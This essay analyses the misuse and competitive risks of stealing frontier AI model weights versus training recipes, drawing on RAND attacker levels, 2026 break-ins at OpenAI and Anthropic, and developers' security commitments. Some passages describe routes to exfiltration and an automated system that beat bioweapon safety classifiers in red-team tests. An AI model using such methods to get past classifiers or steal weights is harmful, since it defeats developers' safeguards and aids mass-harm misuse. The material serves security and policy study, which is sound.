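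The gap in computing power is much wider. 80,000 Hours says the United States has roughly 16 times as much as China, and cites an estimate that this shortage alone should put Chinese models 13 months behind. That estimate is consistent with RAND's numbers. If training compute grows fivefold a year and better algorithms make it three times as effective, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and closing a 16-fold gap takes just over 12 months.

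This gives a rough way to convert a recipe's effect on compute into months. A factor of sixteen is four doublings, so on the 13-month estimate each doubling of effective compute is worth a little over three months. A recipe that made China's chips three times as effective would be worth about five months. A multiplier of 1.7, which the estimate by Ho and colleagues implies for a thief six months behind, would be worth two and a half months. The conversion treats each country as a single developer, so it could easily be wrong for a particular company.

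China has already made up about half of the 13-month lag expected from its shortage of chips. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that distillation helps Chinese companies as much as having four times as many chips would. On the same conversion, that equals 6.5 months, which would explain the whole difference without any contribution from Chinese inventiveness or stolen methods. Toner told the Senate that Chinese scientists are innovative and that several other factors, some legitimate and some not, matter at least as much as distillation. If she is right, either distillation helps less than the Institute for Progress thinks, or the chip shortage should have put China more than 13 months behind.

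Chinese developers can also rent chips abroad, which makes a good recipe more useful to them. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with their training data on suitcases full of hard drives, because sending it over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers there. With eight GPUs each, that many servers could repeat the training of R1 and its base model in about seven weeks. A thief with a much better recipe could use them to train a much better model.

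### Recipes now or weights later?

Aschenbrenner wrote in June 2024 that recipes needed protection first. He expected developers to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most human intellectual work, in about 2027, and argued that they were already working out the necessary methods. A spy who stole those methods in 2024 could use them in 2027, whereas GPT-4's weights would do little for China without the recipe used to train the model.

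He estimated that the secrets were worth at least a tenfold increase in computing power, and possibly a hundredfold. His estimate starts from an efficiency gain of about threefold a year and assumes that American developers would be years ahead if they kept their methods secret. By comparison, he thought controls on chip exports might raise China's costs threefold. He warned that without better security, American companies would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months.

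That period ended in June 2026. Large-scale reinforcement learning, one of the methods he had in mind, reached China before then, as DeepSeek's R1 showed. But nobody has shown that DeepSeek stole it, and other developers also copied OpenAI's idea within months.

Aschenbrenner's valuation looks too high for the China of 2026. If methods improve threefold a year, a lead of six and a half months is worth a factor of about 1.8. A factor of ten would require a lead of about two years. He could reply that the lead is small because the secrets leaked, as he predicted, and the size of the gap doesn't show whether he is right.

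The distillation campaigns are some evidence against the investor Marc Andreessen's assumption, quoted by Aschenbrenner, that China was getting "nightly downloads" of all American AI research and code. Anthropic says that Alibaba alone exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months, as 80,000 Hours reports. A company with the full recipe, let alone the weights, would have less reason to go to such trouble. Chinese intelligence agencies might have material that they don't share with companies, so this counts only against the most extreme version of the claim.

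In *AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, China steals weights instead. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, explains the assumptions behind the theft. Chinese developers stay about six months behind until early 2027, when China steals Agent-2, a fictional American company's best model. By then, AI systems speed up AI research, so a six-month lead can grow by itself. The stolen copy greatly narrows the gap. The US government learns of the theft within a month and helps the company tighten its security.

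Nobody has publicly shown that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights. Google wrote in February 2026 that it had not seen the skilled hacking groups that usually work for governments directly attack frontier models or AI products. But Google can't see every developer's network, and a careful thief might leave no trace.

Dean's forecast of a six-month lag has held up well, but his forecast of Chinese openness has been less accurate. He expected Chinese companies to keep publishing and sharing until the theft brought them close to the frontier. Alibaba has already withheld the weights of its latest flagship model, and China's government has drafted export restrictions.

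The two arguments differ mainly over timing. Aschenbrenner also worries most about a theft of weights, specifically those of an automated AI researcher that China could use to speed up its own work. He thinks recipes matter more until such a model exists. Free models overtook GPT-4 long ago, so a copy stolen in 2024 would now be useless, while a training method stolen that year could have improved every model since. Someone who expects automated researchers next year should therefore worry more about the next set of weights than about methods, while the reverse holds for someone who expects them in ten years.

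### What Chinese hackers have gone after

Google's 2026 findings are the best public evidence of what Chinese state hackers look for. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (2026) summarises Google's report of 8 September, which found that spies and extortion gangs increasingly targeted proprietary AI research and models between April and June. They also went beyond AI companies to organisations that use AI in government, the military and healthcare. Google's main example of state espionage is UNC6508, which targets proprietary AI research at academic, medical and military institutions in North America.

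An earlier Google report describes how the group worked. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese-linked hackers targeted US, Canadian research facilities for a year, Google says*, the group first broke in through REDCap, software that many non-profits use for surveys and databases, and stole login details. It then set up a rule that forwarded any email containing one of nearly 150 search terms to an account it controlled. Such a rule can capture a training trick explained in an email, but not a file of weights. The campaign ran from September 2023 to November 2025. China regularly denies carrying out or condoning such hacking.

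The group was interested in AI, but also in defence intelligence, military strategy in the Indo-Pacific, drones, cyber warfare and medical research. Google did not name the victims, but its description fits universities, hospitals and military research centres better than frontier developers. The campaign is therefore weak evidence of what China would take from OpenAI or Anthropic. Another China-aligned group, TA419, has been trying since at least April 2025 to steal the passwords of AI policy specialists at American think tanks, universities and law firms. These specialists know a lot about what the US government might do, but few have access to weights or training code.

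## Who can carry out each theft, and who else ends up with what was taken?

A terrorist group could gain a lot from the weights of a withheld model, but it probably couldn't steal them. A leading intelligence service probably could, but it would have good reasons to keep them to itself. The danger from a theft therefore also depends on who can carry it out and who gets what was stolen afterwards.

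### Five levels of attacker

In 2024, RAND published a scale of operational capacity that sorts attackers by what they can put into a single operation. The 2026 report uses the same scale.

| Level | People and time | Budget | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some training, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hackers working alone |
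| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, or one insider | Up to $1 million | Famous criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills, one year | Up to $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies and leading state-sponsored groups |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | The few top priorities of the most capable states |

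Criminals range from OC1 to OC3. Well-resourced terrorist organisations are at OC3, so a small cell with no hackers is presumably at OC1 or below. Competitors engaged in industrial espionage are also at OC3. A company that spends $1 billion on a training run could easily afford an OC4 budget, but it lacks the legal cover and access to communications networks that a state gives its own spies.

States with serious intelligence services operate at OC4 or OC5. RAND cites an estimate that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations, enough for 40 to 80 operations at the full OC4 budget. A country that could never train a frontier model may therefore be able to steal one. The most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, so an AI developer doesn't have to be one of their top priorities to become a target.

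RAND put insiders and outside hackers together in OC3 because defending against them costs about the same. Its ratings for OC3 describe whichever member is best at each kind of attack, so a terrorist organisation gets the same rating as a senior researcher who already has access to the developer's systems. The terrorist organisation's real chances are probably much worse than the rating suggests.

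### How experts rated the two thefts

For its 2024 report, RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It listed 38 routes attackers might take to a model's weights and asked the experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely an operation at each level was to succeed by each route. Most experts commented on only a minority of the routes, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so the published scores are a rough midpoint of their opinions. Where an expert's view conflicted with evidence from real attacks, RAND relied on that evidence.

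The experts judged eight of the 38 routes probably feasible only for OC4 or OC5. That leaves up to 30 that a gang, an insider or an industrial spy might manage. But a high score for one route doesn't mean the whole theft is easy. The experts counted a route as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, and a complete theft usually takes several such steps. They also assumed a victim with only basic security, and a frontier developer should be better defended than that.

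The scores may also be too low for states. Several national security experts told RAND that most of the advanced state operations they knew of had never become public. RAND concluded in 2024 that no developer could yet reach the level of security needed against OC5. The experts disagreed most about the top levels. Some thought defences designed for OC3 would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

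Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put similar questions about algorithmic insights to 20 experts, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely. The questions covered 44 attack routes, including six that matter specifically for insights. The experts rated routes that work through people, and other non-hacking routes, as highly feasible for attackers at every capability level from OC1 to OC5. Such attacks often succeed because the developer's staff make mistakes or its procedures are weak, so the attacker needs little skill.

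Someone with $1,000 may therefore have a real chance of learning a developer's secret but very little chance of getting its weights. The two sets of scores aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers converted the second from yes-or-no answers to a five-point scale. An amateur who hears an engineer mention a training trick may also not realise that it matters, and would still not have the code.

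Developers can widen the difference by protecting one asset more than the other. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that secures its weights against OC4 attackers but its training recipe only against OC2 attackers. A skilled gang would probably fail to steal the weights, which it could use itself, but might manage to steal the recipe, which it would have to sell.

### Two terabytes and one kilobyte

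Weights are harder to steal partly because they are so much bigger. In his forecast, Dean compares about 2 terabytes of weights with 1 kilobyte of secrets, or about 170 words of plain text. That kilobyte is a tenth of what he counts as a developer's most important new information in a month. He puts the difference at "around a million times", but 2 terabytes is two billion times as large as 1 kilobyte.

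A full training pipeline is about 50,000 lines of code, or 2 megabytes at 40 characters a line. The code for a recipe is thus about a million times smaller than the weights, and its most valuable ideas may be a thousand times smaller still.

If a developer allowed only 1 gigabyte a day to leave the machines that store its weights, copying 2 terabytes would take about five and a half years, and free models would overtake the stolen one long before the copy was complete. Under the same limit, 2 megabytes of code could leave in about three minutes. RAND includes hardware-enforced limits of this kind in its defences against OC4. Its experts disagreed about them. Some called them extremely useful, while others expected them to fail and get in the way of legitimate work.

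No such limit applies to what an employee remembers. Dean estimated in 2025 that about 1,000 people at a leading American developer had fairly broad access to its algorithmic secrets. He assumed that 0.5% of them were leaking information to a foreign power, either as spies or under pressure, which he says is roughly the rate in the Manhattan Project. If each person leaks independently of the others, the chance that at least one is leaking depends on the number with access as follows.

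| People with access | Chance of at least one spy |
|---|---|
| 20 | 10% |
| 200 | 63% |
| 1,000 | More than 99% |

The 0.5% is a guess, but the pattern would be similar with other small percentages. Some of the experts RAND consulted wanted to reduce the number of people authorised to access the weights to the low tens, though others thought this unnecessary or impractical. Restricting access to a recipe that tightly would be much harder, because researchers can't improve methods they aren't allowed to know.

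### What outsiders have reached so far

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a frontier model's weights as of December 2025, and a confirmed case since then is hard to find. RAND mentions two leaks, of Meta's LLaMA in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024, but both happened after the developers had given copies to outsiders. In 2026, however, outsiders got into the systems of OpenAI and Anthropic.

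The OpenAI case came closer to the theft of a recipe. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* identifies the intruders as three researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India. In July they gained read access to a private OpenAI code repository. Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic’s Claude to break into OpenAI* reports that people familiar with OpenAI's systems describe the repository as a large store of the company's algorithmic secrets and don't think it contains model weights. The researchers say they stopped once they realised they could see sensitive data, and OpenAI found only "limited reads" of code changes and of information about the repository.

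Cathedral, a start-up that does cyber work for the US government, broke into Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems and reached records belonging to some customers and partners. Anthropic says that Cathedral did not reach source code or weights, and that the company cut off access on the day Cathedral reported the break-in, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. Cathedral also saw internal messages and meeting transcripts, where people discuss methods. No one has reported that these contained research secrets, but such conversations can reveal a developer's insights even if its code stays safe.

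Criminals reached some model weights in October, though not those of a frontier developer. They broke into Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies, and got datasets and other AI-related data, according to Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. Fireworks attributes the first of two break-ins to a well-known criminal group that wanted money. 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*, reports that the intruders also accessed some customers' incomplete weights, which UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* calls partially created models. It is unclear whether anyone could run them.

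These cases fit the experts' ratings, since small teams reached or came near the kind of material in a training recipe, and none is known to have reached frontier weights. But we can't infer from them how often real thieves succeed. Hacktron and Cathedral reported what they had done, which a spy would not do, and Hacktron did not try to find out how much further it could get. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #192*, observes that friendly researchers have carried out most of the important hacks so far, and expects that luck to end.

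The Hacktron and Cathedral cases also suggest that the OC scale needs adjusting, because it measures attackers in people, months and dollars, and AI agents now do part of the work. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes an intrusion that Cathedral's own staff had attempted for days without success. Hacktron's three researchers needed about two days, using a version of Claude that Anthropic offers to approved security specialists. Mint reports that, according to the security company ThreatDown, criminals can buy illicit access to such accounts for as little as $800, which is within an OC1 budget.

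A gang with AI hacking agents may be able to do what used to take a bigger team. Defenders can use the same models, and OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work after the summer's incidents. Several of the routes that the experts thought only states could use don't depend on software, so better hacking agents would not help a gang use them.

### When someone else gets the weights

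A group that can't steal weights can still get them from a thief, because every copy of the file works as well as the original and the thief can give one away and keep another. The recipient needs chips and someone who can run the model, but none of the skills the theft required.

Whether thieves pass the weights on depends on their motive. A gang can sell the same file to several buyers, or publish it if the developer refuses to pay. An employee who believes that powerful AI should belong to everyone might release the weights publicly. The employee would already have access that outside attackers lack, and a single upload could permanently end the developer's control over the model.

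A state has much more reason to keep the weights secret. If it published them, its rivals would get the same capabilities, and the developer would learn of the theft. It would also give terrorists a model they might use against it. A state that wanted to help a friendly armed group could answer the group's questions itself without sharing the weights.

But states sometimes lose control of their secrets. RAND lists several US intelligence agencies among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. In 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the US National Security Agency. Hackers whom the US government links to North Korea then used one of them in the WannaCry attack, which infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries. A software update could protect computers against that tool, but anyone who had downloaded a published model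 would be able to keep it.

The chance that a terrorist group receives stolen weights from a particular thief is:

*chance of receiving the weights = chance of the theft × chance that the thief passes them on or loses them*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state has a 20% chance of stealing a model in a given year and, if it succeeds, a 2% chance of letting it get out while it is still better than free models. A gang has a 3% chance of stealing the model and, if it succeeds, a 50% chance of selling or publishing it. The terrorists' chance of getting the model is then 0.4% through the state and 1.5% through the gang, even though the state is more likely to steal it.

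On these numbers, a developer that wants to keep its model from terrorists would gain more from stopping all OC3 thieves than from stopping the state. This changes if AI agents spread OC4 skills more widely, or if the state guards its copy badly. A leak from the state would matter less if it happened only after two years, because free models would probably have caught up by then.

### How a stolen recipe reaches someone who can use it

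Fewer people can use a stolen recipe than can use stolen weights, so a thief who wants to pass a recipe on has to find someone who can use it. A gang has difficulty proving that its recipe works, but this matters less if a rival developer or a state ordered the theft and can judge the result. An intelligence agency can give what it collects to its own country's AI companies.

Part of the recipe may be lost in the theft, because not all of it is written down. An engineer who leaves for a rival can explain the code, but a spy who forwards documents may not understand them. The company that receives the recipe might then have to repeat some of the experiments.

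That company also has a reason to keep the recipe to itself, because sharing it would help its competitors. But it may still publish a model built with the recipe. Suppose a state steals a method that makes models much better at biology and gives it to a developer that releases open weights. Once the developer releases a model trained with that method, a terrorist group that could neither steal the method nor afford to use it can download the model and remove its refusals.

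This route is slower than a leak of weights because the developer has to train the model first. If the last training stage takes three months and testing takes another month, the group gets the capability at least four months after the theft. The group needs no contact with the thief, and the developer may not know that the method was stolen.

Weights can also pass from criminals to competitors. A gang that steals a withheld model could sell a copy to a developer that wants to distil it. The developer would get a better model without breaking into anything, and could delete the stolen file afterwards. If it then published its new weights, anyone could download a model with some of the stolen model's abilities.

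Both paths depend on developers publishing models with the dangerous abilities intact. If more of them weaken those abilities before release or keep their weights private, as some Chinese developers have begun to do, people who can't train models themselves will benefit less from stolen recipes.

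## Is weight theft a misuse risk and recipe theft a competitive one?

The case for treating weight theft as a misuse risk and recipe theft as a competitive one has four premises.

1. A small group that wants to cause mass harm needs a capable model that it can use without oversight.
2. Stolen weights give such a model to people who could never have trained one.
3. A stolen recipe does not, because building a model from it takes chips, data and engineers that small groups lack.
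4. The companies and states that do have these things mostly want to get ahead of their rivals, and have little interest in mass harm.

If all four premises are true, the public has more to fear from stolen weights than from a stolen recipe. But concluding that weight theft is mainly a misuse risk requires a fifth premise, that rivals gain little from another developer's weights.

Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the US House select committee on China, evidently doubts the fifth premise. On 30 September 2026 he wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, which develops Grok. He warned that a hostile non-state group with an advanced model's weights could endanger all of humanity, and that China could wipe out America's lead in AI with one click by stealing them (Alper, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, Reuters).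 The usual argument links misuse to stolen weights and competitive harm to stolen recipes, but Khanna traces both dangers to stolen weights and distinguishes them by who the thief is.

### Do small groups need stolen weights?

The first premise is too strong. Aum Shinrikyo killed people with sarin without any help from AI. The evidence supports a weaker claim, that a frontier model without safeguards could improve the chances of a group that already has a laboratory and some training, though nobody knows by how much. The laboratory trial of models from 2025 found no clear benefit for novices, while Anthropic could not rule out that Mythos 5 would significantly help people with basic training.

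Attackers may also get around a developer's oversight without stealing anything. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap (2026), a public list of safety goals, describes tests of the classifiers that block requests about biological weapons. Between April and September 2026 the company offered outsiders rewards for getting past the classifiers, and it also built an automated system to do the same. The system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons, which covered eight questions and three generations of classifiers. It took one or two days, while the people had taken weeks or months.

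An attacker who built a similar system might get forbidden answers from a model on Anthropic's servers. But Anthropic can repair its classifiers and ban the attacker's account, and neither measure stops someone who holds a stolen copy. If a small group wants a dangerous ability that free models lack, stolen weights are therefore still its most reliable way to avoid oversight, provided it can get them.

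### When a rival gives its models away

The third premise is right about most recipes, but not about cheap post-training methods that a small group could apply to a free model. But a rival could also use a stolen recipe to train a better model and publish the weights.

Some rivals have good reasons to publish their weights. In a joint report with the select committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) argues that Chinese developers release open-weight models as part of a deliberate strategy to make other countries depend on them, with support from state policy and capital. It also finds that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that the investigation focused on Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which owns the coding tool Cursor. The three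 American companies used the Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

If the committees are right, a capability can already pass from an American developer to a Chinese one, and then to anyone who downloads the Chinese developer's model. But the extraction described in public has mostly been distillation, which is only an analogy for what would happen to a stolen recipe. The two chairmen also want the United States to build competing open models, so they have a reason to stress the danger of the Chinese ones.

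The committees also say that China's open-weight strategy has entered its "monetization phase", which counts against the objection. A company that wants to charge for its best model has less reason to give the weights away, which fits Alibaba's decision to withhold its latest flagship. Also, if a developer weakens a model's hacking skills before release, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the public gets the commercial benefit of a stolen recipe with less of the danger.

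Even if a rival publishes a better model with all its abilities intact, the public may gain as well as lose. A better free model can help both a hospital and a criminal gang find flaws in the hospital's software. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that better medical reasoning has very different consequences from a technique that makes it easier to develop weapons of mass destruction. They call it "highly contested" whether society gains or loses when methods that improve AI in general become widely available.

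There is a good case for treating recipe theft as a competitive risk, because the developer's loss is much less disputed than the effect on everyone else. Stealing a general training method usually does its owner some harm, but it could help or harm others. This reasoning doesn't cover a method that mainly makes models better at designing pathogens.

Timing also limits the harm from a stolen general method. If free models would have reached the same level four months later, the attacker gains only four months, which matters more for hacking than for a weapons project that takes years.

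### How a smaller lead could reduce safety work

A theft that looks purely commercial could also endanger the public by making the victim hurry. Anthropic has said that its competitors' behaviour affects how cautious it can be. The Centre for the Governance of AI's analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describes how the company's Responsible Scaling Policy changed. The first version, in 2023, committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

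Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to GovAI, its main justification was that the level of catastrophic risk depends on what all frontier developers do, and that if Anthropic alone slowed down to add protections, less responsible companies could take the lead. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has an appendix on commitments related to competitors, and the company no longer promises to pause when it lacks a significant lead. In April Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause in any circumstances.

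Suppose a developer is three months ahead of its closest rival. It can spend two extra months testing a model and still release first. But if the rival steals a recipe worth two and a half months, one of the earlier estimates, the developer's lead falls to two weeks. With the extra testing, it would then release about six weeks after the rival.

No one has shown that a developer cut its safety work because of a theft, so this objection rests on what companies say about their incentives and on ordinary reasoning about races. Developers also lose their leads in other ways, including distillation, staff moves and independent discovery. A developer in a hurry might release a model with weak safeguards, which makes misuse easier, or a model that causes harm no one intended, which is neither a misuse risk nor a competitive one.

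The same objection applies to stolen weights if they help the rival catch up. It weakens the conclusion about recipe theft but doesn't fix the problems with the conclusion about weight theft.

### States can want a lead and do harm with it

A state can want both to gain a lead and to do harm, though the fourth premise treats these as alternatives. The US government has already acted on the fear that foreign militaries would use American models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models because officials thought military intelligence users in China and other countries of concern might deploy them. Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* reports that Anthropic responded by disabling access to the models worldwide. A newer Fable model was on sale by September.

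Restrictions like these would not affect a state that had stolen the weights, or one that had stolen the recipe and had enough chips to train a similar model for its own forces. The stolen recipe would take longer to become useful, but the armed forces would end up with much the same tool. A government may not need to build the model itself. The House Homeland Security Committee devotes an annex of its report to the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force and Zhipu, the company that publishes the GLM models under the name Z.ai.

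States have reasons for restraint that a group like Aum did not. Others can strike back at their territory and populations, and a pathogen that spreads from person to person would threaten their own citizens. In peacetime, most states would probably use a stolen model to spy, or to prepare attacks on infrastructure without carrying them out, so the premise that they mostly want a lead is fair for those times. In a war, a state could use the same model to attack power grids and water supplies, whether it stole the weights or trained the model with a stolen recipe.

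### Can China erase a lead with one click?

Khanna's warning about China directly challenges the fifth premise. The premise mostly holds for a model already on sale, because a rival can buy access to it, and a stolen copy puts the thief level with the victim only until the victim's next model.

Khanna's warning is much closer to the truth for an unreleased model that can do AI research, since the thief could use it to build its successors. Anthropic considers it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its systems could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, first-rate research teams in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. A model like that would help a weapons programme and a rival developer equally well, so it would make little sense to call its theft mainly a misuse risk.

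Anthropic is also making this forecast about its own product, and it calls the outcome only "plausible". But the fifth premise depends on the forecast being wrong, or at least too early.

### Putting invented numbers on misuse

We can compare the two thefts by writing expected misuse harm as a product:

*expected misuse harm = chance of theft × chance the item reaches someone who would cause mass harm × uplift × harm*

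Uplift here is the increase in that person's or group's chance of a successful attack, compared with using the best free model. Harm is the number of deaths in a successful attack. When someone steals a recipe, the attacker usually receives a model that another developer built with it. The second factor is then roughly the chance that this developer publishes the model while it is still better than other free ones.

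All the inputs in the table are invented. Each row assumes that a successful attack would kill 100,000 people.

| Theft | Chance of theft in a year | Chance of reaching an attacker | Uplift, in percentage points | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a withheld model | 20% | 5% | 1 | 10 |
| Recipe, and the rival keeps its models private | 50% | 0.1% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Recipe, and the rival may publish a model | 50% | 20% | 0.2 | 20 |
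| Recipe, and the rival may publish a weakened model | 50% | 20% | 0.02 | 2 |

The recipe is more likely to be stolen because it is easier to steal. In the second row, the recipe itself has a small chance of reaching an attacker with the means to use it. In the third row, the published model gives a fifth as much uplift as the stolen weights, because free models would have caught up with it a few months later anyway.

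On these numbers, stealing the weights is 20 times as harmful as stealing the recipe if the rival keeps its models private. If there is a 20% chance that the rival publishes one, stealing the recipe is twice as harmful as stealing the weights. The two thefts are equally harmful when the chance of publication is 10%.

The comparison depends most on the chance that a rival publishes a model, which could be close to zero for a secretive company and close to 100% for one that gives everything away. Raising the chance of recipe theft from the table's 50% to 100% would only double the recipe's expected harm. Uplift is the next most important input. In the last row, the rival weakens the model before release, which reduces the expected harm tenfold.

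The figure for weights can also fall to almost nothing if the stolen weights give an attacker little uplift, so the first row applies only to a model with a dangerous ability that free models lack.

The formula accounts for whether the item reaches an attacker but not how many attackers it reaches. Suppose five groups would use a model to attempt mass murder. A gang that sells stolen weights privately might reach one of them, while a published model is available to all five. If each group acts independently, the expected deaths in the third row rise from 20 to 100. The same would be true of stolen weights posted online. In both cases most of the harm comes from publication, and whether the thief took a model or a method matters less.

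The table does not include the benefit to defenders, who could also use a published model to protect themselves. Including it would reduce the figures for hacking more than those for biology, because companies can patch software much faster than governments can produce and distribute a vaccine.

### What developers have promised to protect

Developers' public commitments follow the common conclusion quite closely where they link security to misuse. When Anthropic explained its policy rewrite in 2026, it described the original approach as a set of conditional promises. If a model exceeded a certain capability, such as biological capabilities that could help create weapons, the company would introduce stricter safeguards, including against misuse and theft of the model's weights.

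Under the May 2025 version of the policy, Anthropic would evaluate whether it was "highly protected against non-state attackers attempting to steal model weights" before deploying a model that needed the stricter protections. Those attackers include criminal gangs, terrorist groups and corporate spies. An amendment that month excluded both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders from the standard. Anthropic notes that, until then, the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

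This choice makes sense if the main worry is that terrorists will get the model, since a gang is more likely than a state to pass it on. It makes much less sense for a model that speeds up AI research, because the most worrying thief would then be a state with its own chips.

Anthropic's plans have also covered recipes, though in less detail than weights. In October 2024 Anthropic said it would use several levels of clearance to restrict employees' access to sensitive assets, including training techniques and hyperparameters (the settings for a training run). It also planned regular sweeps of its offices for surveillance devices, which protect conversations far more than files. For weights it planned stricter controls, such as temporary access approved by more than one person, and fake weights as bait for intruders.

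Anthropic's current goals are broader. By July 2027 it wants to have achieved a strong majority of a long list of security improvements that would harden its systems against attempts to compromise "our model weights, model training, etc." It keeps the details of the list private to avoid helping attackers. Compromising training could mean sabotaging it as well as stealing the methods, so the goal doesn't clearly commit the company to protecting recipes. By January 2027 Anthropic also wants central records of all its critical AI development, which AI systems would search for suspicious behaviour by staff or other AI systems. Those searches could catch an employee who copied a code repository, but not one who described a method to a friend in conversation.

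The security standards that OpenAI and Google DeepMind set out in 2025 fit the asymmetry less neatly. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework asked for the same "High" standard of security for models that could seriously help people make biological weapons and for models that could greatly speed up OpenAI's own research. It specified types of control, such as access management, rather than the level of attacker they had to stop.

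Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework used RAND's levels for securing weights against theft. In 2025 it recommended about the second level for models that could help with mass-casualty weapons, and about the third or fourth for models that could accelerate or automate AI research. It therefore recommended the most protection for the weights most useful to a rival developer or state, although its stated concern was that a thief could go on to build still more dangerous models.

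### What politicians ask about

Lawmakers also pay more attention to weights than to recipes. California's 2025 frontier AI law requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights, but not how they secure training methods. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), a set of proposals for governments, counts unauthorised copying of a covered model's weights, or deliberate, malicious changes to them, as a "critical safety incident".

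Khanna asked the five companies for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to get at their weights, and for details of their defences, Alper reports. Republican senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley had written to nine AI companies in April, asking about a wider range of assets but only about Chinese espionage. They cited state-backed programmes, infiltration of companies and coercion, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026).

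In a letter quoted in Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026), senators asked AI companies how many Chinese nationals had direct or indirect privileged access to weights or "weight-adjacent assets". They also asked what support the companies would need to secure their trade secrets and research. The senators treat weights and recipes as parts of one problem, which is reasonable if the thief is China, since it could use both.

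### Why a developer might protect its recipe less

RAND's report gives an example of a company that secures its weights against most state operations but its insights only against individual professional hackers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that the company thinks attackers are more likely to target its weights. The example also seems to follow from the common conclusion, but that isn't the reason they give, and the report takes no position on which theft would do more harm.

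Another reason is that protecting a recipe is burdensome, because it means restricting the people who know it. The table shows some of the measures that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add at each security level to protect insights. Each level also includes the measures from the levels below.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Individual professional hackers | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it, exit procedures for departing staff |
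| 3 | Gangs, insiders, industrial spies | Formal compartments, no personal devices for AI research, monitoring of staff behaviour |
| 4 | Most state operations | Limits on foreign travel, reporting of relationships, remote work only from approved places |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the leading states | No remote work on protected insights, living quarters on site |

Even the highest level is less certain than it looks in the table, since RAND says only that one could plausibly claim it would stop such operations. The experts also disagreed about whether the upper levels were worth their cost. Several from ordinary cybersecurity doubted the value of measures such as soundproofing and shielded rooms, while most of those from the intelligence community thought them essential against states.

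The second level should stop lone hackers, who gain little from a stolen recipe, but it isn't designed to stop insiders, or the rival companies and states that gain most. A developer that chose this level because it saw recipe theft as only a competitive risk would be poorly protected against its competitors.

The choice could still be rational for a company whose methods go out of date within weeks, or whose departing staff take the methods with them anyway. Restrictions on travel and conversation slow research, so a developer could lose more of its lead by protecting its methods than by having some of them stolen. This ignores any harm to the public, which the company would not bear.

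### Weights first, and secrets soon after?

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks that once AI makes AI research ten times faster, weights should be secure enough that even one of China's top-priority hacking operations would have an 80% to 90% chance of failing to steal them within two years. He wants the same level of security for training recipes and other algorithmic secrets soon afterwards. He also wants equally strong protection against unauthorised use inside the company, such as a foreign spy having the model do weapons research on the developer's own chips without needing to copy it.

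The tenfold speed-up in research would quickly make secrets more valuable. At the 2.8-fold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimated, one month of new methods makes a thief's chips about 1.09 times as effective. With the speed-up, one month would produce ten months' worth of methods, which would make the chips about 2.4 times as effective. An insider with a month of notes could then be as useful to a state as one with ten months of notes would be today.

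The estimate depends on whether software progress itself becomes ten times faster or the labour that goes into it increases tenfold. In the second case, a shortage of chips for experiments could keep progress much slower, and Greenblatt thinks that security against the strongest states might then be less urgent.

Greenblatt's order, with weights before recipes, also fits RAND's two scales. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say a developer has to protect its models' weights to a suitable level before it can protect its insights, because the weights can reveal some of the methods used to make them. Aschenbrenner put recipes first in 2024, but he was writing about the years before an automated researcher exists, while Greenblatt is describing what a developer should do once it has one.

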